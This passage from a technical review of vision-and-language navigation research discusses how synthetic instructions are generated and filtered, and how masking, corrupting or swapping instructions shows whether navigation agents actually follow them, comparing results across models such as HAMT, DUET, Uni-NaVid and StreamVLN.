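4. The navigator follows the generated instructions, and a program compares its path with the original route. Instructions for the generator's training pass if the navigator's SPL is 1. Those for the navigator's training pass if nDTW is at least 0.9.
5. The generator trains on the instructions that passed and rewrites the navigator's failed ones. The navigator then trains on the passed and rewritten instructions together, and the loop returns to step 4.

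As in Marky, the turn angles in step 1 matter because the generator no longer has to infer "left" or "right" from images. Without them, the score on a version of SPICE that accounts for direction fell from 28.4 to 24.4.

The researchers ran three rounds. All scores below are from R2R's unseen validation buildings. The baseline uses PREVALENT and the HM3D part of ScaleVLN, with the same image encoder as SRDF.

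| Version | Generator, SPICE | Navigator, SR | Navigator, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.8 | 78.6 | 69.9 |
| Round 1 | 23.7 | 82.4 | 75.9 |
| Round 2 | 25.2 | 83.6 | 77.3 |
| Round 3 | 25.7 | 84.4 | 77.6 |

Two-thirds of the improvement in success came in round 1, before the navigator had filtered anything. That gain came from the stronger generator and from having several instructions per route where ScaleVLN has one. Rounds 2 and 3 added 1.2 and 0.8 points, each about the size of the sampling error. The navigator also had more training in round 3, because it continued from its round 2 weights. The gains from filtering are plausible but much less certain than the gain from the new generator.

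A smaller experiment separates the quality of the instructions from their number. Wang and colleagues pretrained DUET on the same Matterport3D routes with instructions from either PREVALENT or SRDF's round 2 generator, then fine-tuned it on R2R. The success rate was higher with SRDF's instructions, by 2.0 points with one instruction per route, 2.5 with three and 4.1 with six. Because the routes were the same, this is good evidence that better pretraining instructions help even after fine-tuning. The gap presumably grew because six versions of a poor instruction often repeat its mistakes.

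Adding low-quality instructions to the generator's training data did not improve it. SPICE was 23.7 with human instructions alone and 23.5 or 23.6 when ScaleVLN's or PREVALENT's instructions were added. Adding filtered SRDF instructions raised it to 23.9 with 100 buildings and 25.2 with 800. Text quality matters here because a generator learns to write by imitating the text, whereas a navigator can still learn from the images and routes when the text is bad.

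On R2R's test split, the final navigator scored 78% SPL and an 85% success rate, compared with 76% and 86% for people. The comparison favours the navigator slightly, because it receives a full panorama at each position while people saw only the view ahead. It had also trained on millions of shortest paths, which would have favoured direct routes. Its oracle success was 4 points above its success rate, the same difference as for people, so it had become about as good as they were at stopping.

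The navigator also improved on the long, indirect routes of R4R, succeeding in 64.4% of episodes compared with 47.8% for the best earlier system. Its nDTW (56.5%) and SDTW (44.6%) were also higher than before. Dividing SDTW by the success rate gives an average path match of 0.69 among successes, below the 0.74 of HAMT with ScaleVLN, so some of the added successes probably followed the described route loosely. However, the agents differ in design, and DUET can go back to earlier positions, which can lower its path match.

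### What the filter lets through

SRDF's filter counts an instruction as a good description of the original route if the navigator ends up on that route, but the navigator may have taken it anyway. Suppose the generator writes "Climb the stairs and go to the bedroom" for the example house. If the navigator usually turns right on landings, it reaches the correct bed and the instruction passes, even though it leaves out the word "right".

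This would happen even with a navigator that reads perfectly. In the invented hall whose exits serve 60%, 30% and 10% of routes, suppose half of the instructions identify the exit and half fit all three, and the navigator takes the most common exit whenever the text is unclear. All the clear instructions pass, and so do 60% of the vague ones, so the share of vague instructions falls only from 50% to 37.5%. If routes used the three exits equally, it would fall to 25%.

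The filter is therefore stricter the more a route departs from the navigator's default behavior. SRDF keeps every route in the navigator's training data and rewrites the failed instructions, which limits the resulting bias. But a vague instruction for a common route can pass the filter, in which case it is never rewritten. The generator's training data are more exposed to this bias because they include only passing examples, which will over-represent the routes that the navigator takes by default.

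An SPL of 1 also doesn't guarantee the perfect match that the paper assumes. Positions in the HM3D graphs are 1.41 metres apart on average, so a navigator that stops two positions early is usually still within 3 metres of the goal. It has walked less than the shortest distance, so it scores 1. The nDTW threshold is stricter. On a route with six positions, it allows a total deviation of about 1.9 metres, so a navigator can stop one position early but not two.

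Wang and colleagues tested whether the filter selects better text. They generated one instruction for each of 783 validation routes and kept the best 400 by different measures. The average SPICE was 23.7 without a filter, 24.4 when they selected by image-text similarity and 25.4 when they selected by the navigator's nDTW. A generator trained on the navigator's selection also improved more (to 25.2) than one trained on instructions selected by image-text similarity (23.9).

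So the filter is useful, but this test compares instructions for different routes. An instruction for a walk down a single corridor would score well on both measures because the route is easy to describe and guess. Comparing several instructions for the same route would remove this problem. A stricter filter could also run the navigator without the instruction, and keep only instructions that make it more likely to take the right route.

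*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) uses a language model to discard any instruction with four or more consecutive moves that mention no landmark, such as "go straight" or "turn left". The model receives only the text, so it can discard accurate directions and keep a fluent description of the wrong room.

*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) generates instructions for paths that the agent has already explored during training, then checks them for consistency. The check is necessary because such paths often contain loops and detours. Because the agent chose the paths, even accurate instructions could reinforce its habits, depending on how varied its exploration is.

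### Why the studies disagree

The measured benefit of Marky's instructions depends greatly on the training stage. They raised RxR success by 27 points in Kamath and colleagues' agent before separate fine-tuning. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, adding about a million Marky instructions to HAMT's pretraining raised success by 1.5 points, from 51.4% to 52.9%, after fine-tuning on human RxR data. The agents and training methods differ, so fine-tuning cannot account for the whole difference, but the second result alone would understate the instructions' value.

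Once all agents have fine-tuned on R2R, the quality of the generated instructions has only a modest effect in both studies. Scrambling every word lowered HAMT's score by 1.9 points, and replacing the text with irrelevant instructions lowered it by 6.0. SRDF's better text raised DUET's score by between 2.0 and 4.1 points over PREVALENT. The results are compatible, although Zhu and colleagues stress how little bad text hurts and Wang and colleagues stress how much good text helps.

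The effect of shuffling also depends on the benchmark. On RxR, shuffling all the words in the pretraining text lowered HAMT's success from 51.4% to 41.3%, about five times the loss on R2R. The R2R agent may have been less sensitive to shuffling partly because it also had a million generated instructions. But when Zhu and colleagues pretrained on human R2R data alone, shuffling within sentences lowered success by 2.0 points, still less than the 4.7-point drop on RxR. RxR's longer instructions usually contain several turns and many landmarks, so a scrambled version no longer shows which "left" belongs to which door.

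The RxR results also show that much of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning to handle language in general. Pretraining on fluent instructions from the wrong routes gave 45.4% success, compared with 34.7% without pretraining, a gain nearly two-thirds as large as that from normal instructions. Instructions from the right routes did only slightly better than these when their words were shuffled within sentences (46.7%), and worse when all their words were shuffled (41.3%). If the main benefit came from linking words to a particular route, the shuffled instructions should have done clearly better than the fluent ones, because they still named the right objects.

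The kind of error also matters. Shuffling keeps the right words, so an agent still gains by using them on short routes. Random mismatches make the text useless for choosing moves, so an agent does best in pretraining by ignoring it. The Speaker's mistakes are harder to handle because its text is partly right, and an agent cannot tell when "left" is correct. As in the example of the fork with three exits, such mistakes can remove most of the incentive to use the instructions even when most of them are correct.

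Vagueness may be the flaw in instructions that contributes most to the shortcut, but none of these experiments varied it separately. "Leave the room" is fluent, accurate and matched to its route, so it would pass as a good instruction in every comparison above. To measure the effect of vagueness, researchers would have to train agents on the same routes with two sets of accurate instructions, one that identifies the exit at each fork and one that does not.

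## Tests that remove or corrupt the instruction

Researchers have tested how much a trained agent depends on its instruction by removing the instruction, masking some of its words or changing them. Varying the training text doesn't measure this dependence, only what an agent can learn from. Most of these tests used agents that predate ScaleVLN and SRDF, so they are weak evidence about whether scale has since removed the shortcut, though they are good evidence that it existed.

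### Agents trained without instructions

Thomason and colleagues trained their text-free version of the original R2R network in two ways. In teacher forcing, the agent trains only on the reference routes. In student forcing, it follows its own predictions and learns the correct move from each position it reaches, much as in DAgger. Krantz and colleagues used teacher forcing for their comparison with free movement. The table gives success rates.

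| Benchmark and training | Seen, with text | Seen, no text | Unseen, with text | Unseen, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, teacher forcing | 27.1 | 21.2 | 19.6 | 16.6 |
| R2R, student forcing | 38.6 | 30.6 | 21.8 | 13.3 |
| R2R-CE, teacher forcing | 25 | 18 | 20 | 17 |

With teacher forcing, the agents without instructions reached about 85% of the full agents' scores in unseen buildings. The ratio is high mainly because the full agents got so little from the text. On R2R, the agents without instructions did no better than walking straight in a random direction, which succeeds 16.3% of the time, so the ratio is not evidence of a strong exploration prior. Learned habits helped more in the continuous setting, where a random walker succeeds only 3% of the time, though part of that gain is learning not to get stuck.

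Krantz and colleagues raised success to 32% with a better network and more training, but they ran their no-instruction test only on the simplest network, so it can't show whether the extra 12 points came from using the instructions. A stronger agent may also explore better without instructions, so a weak agent's no-instruction score isn't a reliable baseline for it. Thomason and colleagues recommended that every new paper report scores with the language removed and with the images removed.

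### Removing the instruction after training

Training an agent without text measures how well it can do on a dataset through habits alone. Lian and colleagues made the same comparison for robot arms. Removing the text only after training shows how the agent behaves without its usual input.

The second test is easier to run but harder to interpret, because an empty instruction is unlike the training data. An agent that has learned to stop once it has carried out the whole instruction could treat an empty one as already complete and stop in the entrance hall. It would then score zero, even if it normally chose most of its moves out of habit.

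Hahn and colleagues used this second test on VLN-BERT. Masking every word lowered its success rate in unseen buildings from 55.9% to 30.2%. That is still nearly twice what walking in a random direction achieves, but it may overstate the exploration prior. VLN-BERT ranks routes proposed by another agent, which normally has the instruction, so the shortlist may already reflect the text. However, a good shortlist alone doesn't guarantee 30%, since one retrained version of VLN-BERT scored only 14.0% when the researchers masked the images instead of the words.

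They then tried three changes to the training:

- **Shuffled routes.** They added wrong answers made by putting the views of the correct route in the wrong order.
- **Spatial masking.** For the last ten passes of one pretraining stage, the model had to fill in every spatial word, such as "left" or "past", and no other words.
- **Direction-heavy text.** They added about 6,000 routes in the training buildings. A program wrote the instructions from the route's coordinates, giving turns and distances but almost no objects.

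| Version of VLN-BERT | Normal SR | No-instruction SR | Difference | SR with "left" and "right" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9 | 30.2 | 25.7 | 56.1 |
| Shuffled routes | 59.0 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 56.4 |
| Shuffled routes and spatial masking | 60.6 | 31.9 | 28.7 | 57.4 |
| Direction-heavy text | 54.5 | 25.7 | 28.8 | 54.0 |

Shuffling and spatial masking together raised the normal success rate by 4.7 points and the no-instruction score by only 1.7, so most of the improvement depended on having the instruction. The model also became slightly more sensitive to swapped directions. These effects are small, though. The researchers' standard VLN-BERT scored 3.4 points below its published result, which they attribute to different hardware and drivers, so a difference of a point or two means little.

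Direction-heavy text widened the gap between normal and no-instruction scores by about as much, but normal success didn't improve. The gap grew because the model did worse without text. A larger gap alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has become better at following instructions.

This third change was also a small test of scale, since it increased the number of training routes from 4,675 to about 11,000. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the larger set improved performance, and they blame the model's failures on too few and too similar environments. But VLN-BERT improved only in seen buildings, from 66.7% to 68.0%, and got worse in unseen ones. Even accurate text with many turn directions did not make it use the words "left" and "right". An agent that chooses one move at a time gained about 1.5 points from the same data.

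### Which words agents depend on

Hahn and colleagues also masked one kind of word at a time. Besides VLN-BERT, they tested AirBERT, which ranks routes in the same way, and Recurrent VLN-BERT, which picks one move at a time. The scores are success rates in unseen R2R buildings.

| Change to the instruction | VLN-BERT | AirBERT | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 66.5 | 62.8 |
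| Nouns masked | 43.7 | 49.9 | 43.9 |
| Spatial words masked | 55.6 | 64.6 | 49.6 |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.6 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.1 | 66.0 | 46.7 |

The two ranking models hardly reacted to reversed directions. They compare complete routes, so they can often pick the right one by checking which route passes the objects in the instruction. Recurrent VLN-BERT has to choose each move before it sees what comes later, and it lost 8 points when "left" and "right" were removed and 16 points when they were wrong. The extra 8 points suggest that it often turned in the direction given in the text, since wrong words should have done little more harm than missing ones if strange wording alone had caused the errors.

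The ranking models probably use other words as well as nouns. With all nouns masked, VLN-BERT still scored 13.5 points higher than with no text, even though masking any one other kind of word made almost no difference. When several kinds of words carry the same information, masking them one at a time hides their contribution.

Masking many words can also hurt an agent because so little text remains. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, controlled for this by masking the same number of randomly chosen words. They tested nine agents, six of them indoors. The table shows how much success fell in unseen buildings, as a percentage of each agent's normal score.

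| Agent and benchmark | Objects masked | Same number of random words | Directions masked | Same number of random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, R2R | 36 | 31 | 23 | 11 |
| FAST, R2R | 38 | 26 | 23 | 12 |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT, R2R | 21 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| PREVALENT, R2R | 20 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| CLIP-ViL, English RxR | 48 | 35 | 39 | 14 |
| HAMT, English RxR | 32 | 23 | 28 | 9 |

All six agents relied more on object words and direction words than on random words. On RxR, masking direction words lowered performance by about 19 to 25 percentage points more than masking random words did, compared with 8 to 12 points on R2R. Zhu and colleagues suggest that RxR's indirect routes make directions more important. The agents also differ between the benchmarks, so the routes may not explain the whole difference.

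PREVALENT kept 80% of its success when the instructions contained no object words, for a success rate of about 46%. In the example house, the instruction would still contain "climb", "turn right" and "stop", which is enough to choose correctly on the landing.

The same study's evidence is less convincing for number words, such as "third" in "third door". Replacing them with other numbers lowered HAMT's success rate by a relative 6%, compared with 5% for masking them and 3% for masking random words. The researchers interpret this as some ability to count, but the difference between 5% and 6% is only about ten episodes out of 2,000.

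### Depending on words without connecting them to the scene

An agent can depend heavily on text without grounding it in what it sees. Zhu and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction intact and editing the images to hide the objects it mentions. HAMT's success fell by 23% when those objects were hidden and by 20% when the same number of random objects were hidden. For PREVALENT, the drops were 13% and 11%. If the agents had been looking for the objects named in the text, hiding them should have lowered success much more than hiding others.

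Hu and colleagues had already found something similar by removing the images. In unseen buildings, their version of the Self-Monitoring agent succeeded in 39.7% of episodes without images and 40.5% with them. The agent without images still used the instruction, but it could only match the words to the shape of the navigation graph and could not identify objects such as a couch or a bathtub.

Other tests suggest that agents did make some connection between words and images. Replacing object words with the names of random objects lowered the Transformer-based agents' performance more than masking the words did. Flipping some of the images left to right reduced HAMT's success by 47%.

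### Tests of single skills

Success over a whole route is a crude measure of any one skill, because one early mistake can ruin the rest of the episode. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, tested single decisions instead. They cut an RxR route and its instruction short at the same point and made the agent follow the shortened route to its end. They then added a command such as "Turn right and walk forward" and measured how the probabilities of the agent's next moves changed. They kept only positions with other exits, so the agent couldn't obey just by taking the only one available.

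They mainly tested HAMT. When a shortened instruction had nothing added, the model assigned a probability of about 65% to stopping, the correct action when the text runs out. Adding a turning command lowered this to about 19% and raised the probability of moving in the requested direction by 38 points for "left" and 44 for "right". Some probability remained on going forward, the most common direction in the training routes. The exploration prior therefore still had some effect, but a clear command could largely override it.

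Commands that named an object, such as "walk towards the chair", had much less effect, raising the probability of moving towards the object by about 7 percentage points. HAMT's errors were much like those of a simple agent with a bias towards going forward. HAMT also responded weakly to the names of neighbouring rooms, and hardly at all when the room was several moves away.

Yang and colleagues compared HAMT with two versions of an older agent. Each agent's score is the average probability, in per cent, that it gave to the correct moves.

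| Agent | Stop | Turn | Object | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | 62.7 | 27.1 | 11.1 | 23.6 |
| EnvDrop with CLIP image features | 66.8 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 26.8 |
| HAMT | 71.7 | 43.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

The agents are in order of their overall success on RxR. The more successful ones were better at stopping, and HAMT was much better at turning, but there was almost no progress on objects. An agent that spread its probability evenly over stopping and four exits would give 20% to each, so 12% is very low.

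An agent may use object words to judge how far along the route it is without being able to head for a particular chair. That could explain why these words mattered so much in the masking tests despite this result. The test is also slightly unfair, since chairs, tables and pictures were among the most common targets and a room often contains several of them.

These results come from agents that don't use a large vision-and-language model. *NavSpace* (2025) covers newer navigation models and claims to be the first benchmark of their spatial perception.

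### Corrupted instructions and newer agents

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that move freely by corrupting their instructions. NaVid and Uni-NaVid build on large pretrained models, while ETPNav plans on a map it builds as it moves. The table shows the change in success rate on English RxR instructions, in percentage points.

| Change to the instruction | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
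|---|---|---|---|
| Important words in capitals | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 50% masking | −12 | −21 | −28 |
| Friendly or novice style | −13 to −18 | −24 to −27 | −26 to −33 |
| Professional or formal style | −22 to −26 | −31 to −36 | −37 to −40 |

With every word masked, all three agents navigated almost at random. If they did no better than the random walker in Krantz and colleagues' setting, they did worse than an agent could do by following simple habits. They may rely almost entirely on the text, or the long string of mask symbols may have disrupted them.

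The style results show why a drop in success is not evidence that an agent uses its instructions correctly. A language model rewrote each instruction in a different tone and was meant to keep the meaning. An agent that understood its instructions should lose little from a change of tone and a lot from missing words. Yet all three agents lost more from a professional or formal style than from 50% masking. Jiang and colleagues attribute the losses to unfamiliar vocabulary. The rewriting may also have removed some details, and the comparison with masking is rough because the paper describes the masked words as both non-essential and random.

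The same paper's results by language are a better substitute for a no-instruction test. Uni-NaVid had trained mostly on the English part of RxR. It succeeded in 59% of episodes with American English instructions and 55% with Indian English ones, but only 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, which had trained on all three languages, scored between 54% and 60% on each version, so the Hindi and Telugu episodes are not much harder. Uni-NaVid mostly cannot use a Telugu instruction, even though the text is fluent, so these results are fairly strong evidence that about four-fifths of its success on English RxR depends on understanding the instruction. However, unfamiliar text could also disrupt the model.

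That result concerns one agent and doesn't show what more data changed. None of the studies described here gives a no-instruction score for an agent trained on ScaleVLN, Marky-Gibson or SRDF-20M, which would be the most direct test of whether scale removes the shortcut. DUET's success rose by 3.7 points when Wang and colleagues added the HM3D part of ScaleVLN. Training both versions again without any text would show how much the exploration prior had improved. If the no-instruction score also rose by about four points, a better prior could explain the whole gain, but if the score stayed the same, that explanation would be unlikely. Removing the text at test time from the two agents trained with instructions would then show whether the one with more data depended more on the text.

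### Wrong steps and missing targets

Another approach is to give the agent a fluent instruction that contains a mistake. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes *Mind the Error* (2024) as putting errors into individual steps while keeping the goal valid. Jiang and colleagues cite it as finding that such errors can reduce success by 25%. A large drop suggests that the agent was following the steps, but a small drop is harder to interpret because the agent may have ignored the wrong step or noticed the conflict and recovered.

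Su and colleagues instead changed the target, using a language model to replace the object in each REVERIE instruction with a plausible one that wasn't in the room. In the example house, "fetch the lamp beside the bed" might become "fetch the clock beside the bed". An object detector checked every panorama in the room, and a manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%. The agent has to reach the room, look around, and either find the object or report that it is missing.

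The unseen validation set has 718 pairs of instructions. Both instructions in a pair have the same starting point and target room, but one is impossible to carry out. An agent that reached the room but ignored the name of the object would therefore be right about half the time. DUET, with an added "not found" action, reached the room in 53.8% of all episodes and both reached it and made the correct decision in 33.8%, so it was right in about 63% of the episodes in which it reached the room. The researchers' system, ROAM, combines a trained navigator with a language model that searches the room. Its GPT-4o version reached the room in 62.6% of episodes and was right in about 66% of those.

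Both systems did only moderately better than guessing. Standard benchmarks would miss this weakness, because their targets always exist and an agent that stops in a likely place often succeeds. The agent may be ignoring the noun, but it may also read "clock" correctly and then mistake something else for one, or give up before it has seen the whole room. DUET saw only 69.5% of the objects in the room on average. When the GPT-3.5 version of ROAM wrongly reported an existing object missing, the researchers attributed 55.7% of the errors to not reaching the room, 31.0% to trouble recognising the object and 13.3% to poor exploration.

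### Failures caused by ambiguous instructions

Agents sometimes fail because the instruction is ambiguous. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguish directional ambiguity, where several routes fit the text, from docking ambiguity, where several stopping places do. They used vision-language models to score episodes for both, with lower scores indicating more serious ambiguity. For directional ambiguity, failed episodes averaged 51.7 and successful ones 77.3. For docking ambiguity, failed episodes scored 17.7 points lower than successful ones.

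Vague instructions, rather than the shortcut, could plausibly explain failure. If "Leave the room" fits three doors, even an agent that understands the instruction perfectly has to guess. But the evidence is a correlation, and long routes through complicated buildings could produce both vaguer instructions and more failures.

Human success rates on the same kinds of instructions suggest how many agent failures ambiguity can explain. On R2R, the best agents now succeed about as often as people, so ambiguity could account for many of the remaining failures. On RxR, the human success rate is about 20 points higher than *LightNav-0*'s on the continuous version. The tasks differ in how the follower moves, but most RxR instructions are evidently clear enough for a person, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the agents' failures there.

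Wang and colleagues responded to the ambiguity by giving their agent, StereoNav, the target's exact or approximate location and marking it in the camera images. StereoNav succeeds in 81.1% of R2R-CE episodes and 67.5% of RxR-CE episodes. They report that it used less training data than earlier systems, and that the amount of data correlates only weakly with success across systems. But an agent that can see where the goal is can walk towards it without reading the instruction, so StereoNav's scores don't show how well it follows instructions.

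## Tests that give two instructions in the same situation

When an agent fails with an empty or masked instruction, it may have needed the missing information, or the strange text may have confused it. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity with a counterfactual instruction, a feasible instruction that calls for a different action in the same situation. In the example house, they would bring the agent to the landing, then tell it to turn right in one run and left in another. Its position, view and memory of the climb would be the same in both runs.

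When only the instruction changes between two runs, it accounts for any difference in the agent's behaviour, apart from randomness in how the model picks its actions. Both instructions are fluent and possible to carry out, so unfamiliar text is a much weaker explanation for failure. Each has a known correct action, so researchers can check whether the agent changed its behaviour correctly, which a drop in success after masking can't show. An agent also can't succeed in both runs by relying on an exploration prior. If it always turns right on landings, it will be correct in one run and wrong in the other, even if that habit works well on R2R.

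Yang and colleagues added commands, such as "Turn right and walk forward", in a similar way, but their agents moved along a graph. For NavBind, Sun and colleagues built pairs of full-length instructions for vision-language-action models that move freely.

### Splicing instructions at a fork

NavBind starts from pairs of human-annotated English routes in R2R-CE and RxR-CE that run through the same stretch of a building in the same direction, then leave a fork by different exits. In the example house, one route might start in the hall, with the instruction "Climb the stairs and turn right. Walk past the bathroom and stop beside the bed." The other might start in the kitchen, with "Leave the kitchen, go upstairs, then turn left and wait by the desk." Because the routes share the stairs, the agent reaches the landing facing the same way on both, so "left" means the same exit.

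Existing annotations divide each instruction into short segments and link each segment to the part of the route it describes. Sun and colleagues used them to cut both instructions at the fork and join the beginning of each to the ending of the other. The agent that starts in the hall would have a second instruction, "Climb the stairs and then turn left and wait by the desk." A program replays the route from the hall to the landing, so the model has the same images and past actions whichever ending it gets.

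For each exit, the researchers recorded a reference sequence of up to four actions, each forward, left, right or stop. They kept only cases where the two sequences differ, which left 3,252 contexts from 1,648 pairs of routes. CAST, a training method, also pairs alternative instructions with actions, but for short branches.

The researchers acknowledge that some spliced instructions may be ambiguous or read unnaturally at the join. They also note that four actions capture only the immediate response. Uni-NaVid and JanusVLN, two of the models they tested, move 25 centimetres or turn 30 degrees at a time, so four actions cover at most one metre. An agent that continues for another metre before turning the right way would seem not to have responded.

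### The likelihood difference and Both+

The simplest measure is how often a model produces exactly the same actions under both instructions. The reference sequences always differ, so a model that does this can match at most one of them. But a model can change its actions and still be wrong both times, or keep the same actions while its probabilities shift towards the correct ones. Sun and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the model assigned to each reference sequence.

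Let L be the model's average log loss over the tokens in a reference sequence, where a token is one unit of its output. For the exit on the right, the difference is

d(right) = L(right-hand actions, given "left") − L(right-hand actions, given "right").

It is positive if the matching instruction makes the correct actions more likely.

Suppose the tokens for going right have an average probability of 0.60 when the instruction says "right" and 0.40 when it says "left". Then d(right) is ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. Suppose the tokens for going left have an average probability of 0.50 with the matching instruction and 0.45 with the other, so d(left) is ln(0.50/0.45), or 0.11. The mean d for this context is 0.26. Since exp(0.26) is about 1.29, the matching instruction makes each token about 29% more likely. (The averages here are geometric means.)

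Both differences are positive, so this context counts towards Both+, the percentage of contexts in which each exit's actions are more likely under the matching instruction. Sun and colleagues compare Both+ with 25%, the value expected if each difference independently had an even chance of being positive.

The independence assumption is doubtful. If the only choice is between left and right, an instruction that makes "right" more likely must make "left" less likely, so the differences are either both positive or both negative. A model that reacted to instructions at random would then score 50%. If the two sequences share actions, such as a first step forward, one difference can tend to be positive when the other is negative, which pushes the chance level below 25%. Because the chance level can be as high as 50%, only a score above that can rule out a random reaction.

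### Four models with similar success rates

Sun and colleagues tested released versions of four models. *Uni-NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a single model trained to follow directions, search for objects, answer questions and follow people. *StreamVLN* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats navigation as a running dialogue in which the model responds to each new image with actions. *JanusVLN* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds features from a network that recovers 3D geometry from ordinary images. *FutureNav* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of features and is also trained to predict the features of its next view.

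The last column of the table gives the symmetric KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the four actions change when the instruction changes, whether or not they change in the right direction.

| Model | RxR-CE SR (%) | Same actions (%) | Mean d | Likelihood gain per token | Both+ (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1 | 85.8 | 0.013 | 1% | 29.2 | 0.01 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4 | 32.4 | 0.836 | 131% | 80.4 | 0.82 |
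| JanusVLN | 51.4 | 30.8 | 0.364 | 44% | 72.9 | 0.45 |
| FutureNav | 54.5 | 25.5 | 0.441 | 55% | 70.6 | 0.62 |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate, but its action at the fork hardly changes with the instruction, and its Both+ score is consistent with chance. The few changes that do occur may be partly noise, because Uni-NaVid samples each action from its predicted probabilities, while StreamVLN always picks the most likely action.

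The evidence that the most successful model follows instructions least is weaker than it looks in the table. Uni-NaVid leads StreamVLN by only 1.7 points, which could be sampling error. Its 56.1% success rate is also for the released version of the model, while the original paper reports 48.7%, which would put it last. The evidence is much stronger that models with almost the same success rate can differ greatly in how they respond to an instruction.

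Uni-NaVid's result is hard to reconcile with NavTrust, where it did far worse with Telugu instructions than with English ones. A model that barely responds to instructions should do almost as well when they are in a language it can't process. Perhaps Uni-NaVid does respond, but more than four actions after the fork. The Telugu text may also have disrupted the model, or the replayed history in NavBind may not have suited the way it stores past images. Letting the model finish its route under each instruction would help settle this, since the two instructions lead to different places.

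The other three models respond to the instruction, but not all of their changes come from following it. In another comparison, Sun and colleagues kept the ending of the instruction fixed and changed the history, along with the first part of the instruction, which describes that history. In the example house, the agent would arrive from the kitchen instead of the hall but still have to turn left, so its next actions should stay the same. Yet JanusVLN changed its actions in 75% of cases and FutureNav in 72%, about as often as when the ending changed (69% and 75%). StreamVLN changed its actions less often with a new history (49%) than with a new ending (68%).

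The action probabilities are more reassuring. For all three models, a new history produced a KL divergence of about 0.32, and a new ending between 0.45 and 0.82. The instruction therefore mattered more than the irrelevant change in history, but JanusVLN and FutureNav are evidently close to undecided at many forks, so a small shift in the probabilities changes which action they take.

The values of d are not strictly comparable between models because FutureNav writes each action as text, such as TURN_LEFT, which may take several tokens. Once it has produced the first part of an action's name, the rest is often predictable whatever the instruction says, which pulls the average towards zero. This should have little effect on Both+, which depends only on whether d is positive, or on KL, which uses only the four actions, and StreamVLN leads on both measures.

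Path fidelity on RxR-CE matches these results better than success does. StreamVLN has an nDTW of 63.7%, FutureNav 61.8% and JanusVLN 59.1%, which is the same order as their d and KL. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model that takes the instructed exit would plausibly also stay closer to the described path.

### Where StreamVLN responds most and least

Sun and colleagues found that StreamVLN reacted most strongly when the two instructions called for opposite turns. It repeated its actions 27% of the time in those contexts, with a mean d of 1.01. The figures were 37% and 0.74 for forward against left, and 33% and 0.84 for forward against right. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in HAMT, which kept some probability on going forward even after a command to turn.

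The model reacts less when the completed part of the instruction is longer:

| Length of the completed part | Same actions (%) | Mean d |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 47 tokens | 30.8 | 0.89 |
| 48 to 76 tokens | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| 77 tokens or more | 35.6 | 0.77 |

An agent following a long instruction has to work out which part it has already carried out, and this probably gets harder as the completed part grows. Length may not be the only cause, though, because the longest instructions presumably come mostly from RxR, which uses the same buildings as R2R but different routes and wording. The decline is also modest, since even in the longest group the matching instruction more than doubles the likelihood of each correct token.

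The comparison between original and spliced instructions is relevant to memorisation because StreamVLN trained on the routes in R2R and RxR, and 2,367 of NavBind's contexts join two instructions from the training set. Only 385 come entirely from unseen buildings. The headline scores therefore mostly reflect behaviour in familiar buildings, on routes where the model was trained to continue in one particular way.

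The average loss was higher for spliced instructions than for original ones, by 0.134 on the training routes and 0.061 in unseen buildings. Sun and colleagues consider this consistent with overfitting to the original pairs. The gap in unseen buildings can't come from memorised routes, so awkward joins probably explain it, and they may account for a similar amount on the training routes. That would leave about 0.07 for memorisation, which is small compared with StreamVLN's mean d of 0.836. Knowing the original route gives the model a slight bias that a clear instruction can usually overcome.

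### The training data of the four models

The success rates that Sun and colleagues list for JanusVLN and FutureNav match those of the versions trained only on data from the two benchmarks. The rate they list for StreamVLN matches that of a version whose training data also includes ScaleVLN.

| Model | Parameters | Data for following directions | Other data | SR (%) | Mean d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
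| Uni-NaVid | 7 billion | 2.4 million samples from R2R-CE and RxR-CE | 483,000 samples of object search, 544,000 of following people, 250,000 of navigating to answer questions; 2.3 million of video questions and captions | 56.1 | 0.013 |
| StreamVLN | 7 billion | 450,000 clips from R2R, RxR and EnvDrop; 300,000 from ScaleVLN; 240,000 from DAgger | 248,000 samples of video questions; 230,000 of mixed images and text | 54.4 | 0.836 |
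| JanusVLN | 7 billion | R2R-CE and RxR-CE | None | 51.4 | 0.364 |
| FutureNav | 4 billion | 2.43 million samples from R2R-CE and RxR-CE | None | 54.5 | 0.441 |

The counts use different units, since a StreamVLN clip contains many steps and a FutureNav sample is a single decision. Zeng and colleagues' larger version of JanusVLN used 155,000 routes from ScaleVLN, or 9.2 million pairs of images and actions. StreamVLN's 300,000 ScaleVLN clips cover about as many routes, so StreamVLN probably had far more training in following directions than the other three models.

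StreamVLN is the only one of the four models trained on ScaleVLN's synthetic instructions, and it responds most strongly to a change of instruction, as would be expected if synthetic data strengthened grounding. But StreamVLN also differs from the others in its base model, its memory and its mix of general image and text data, any of which could produce the same result.

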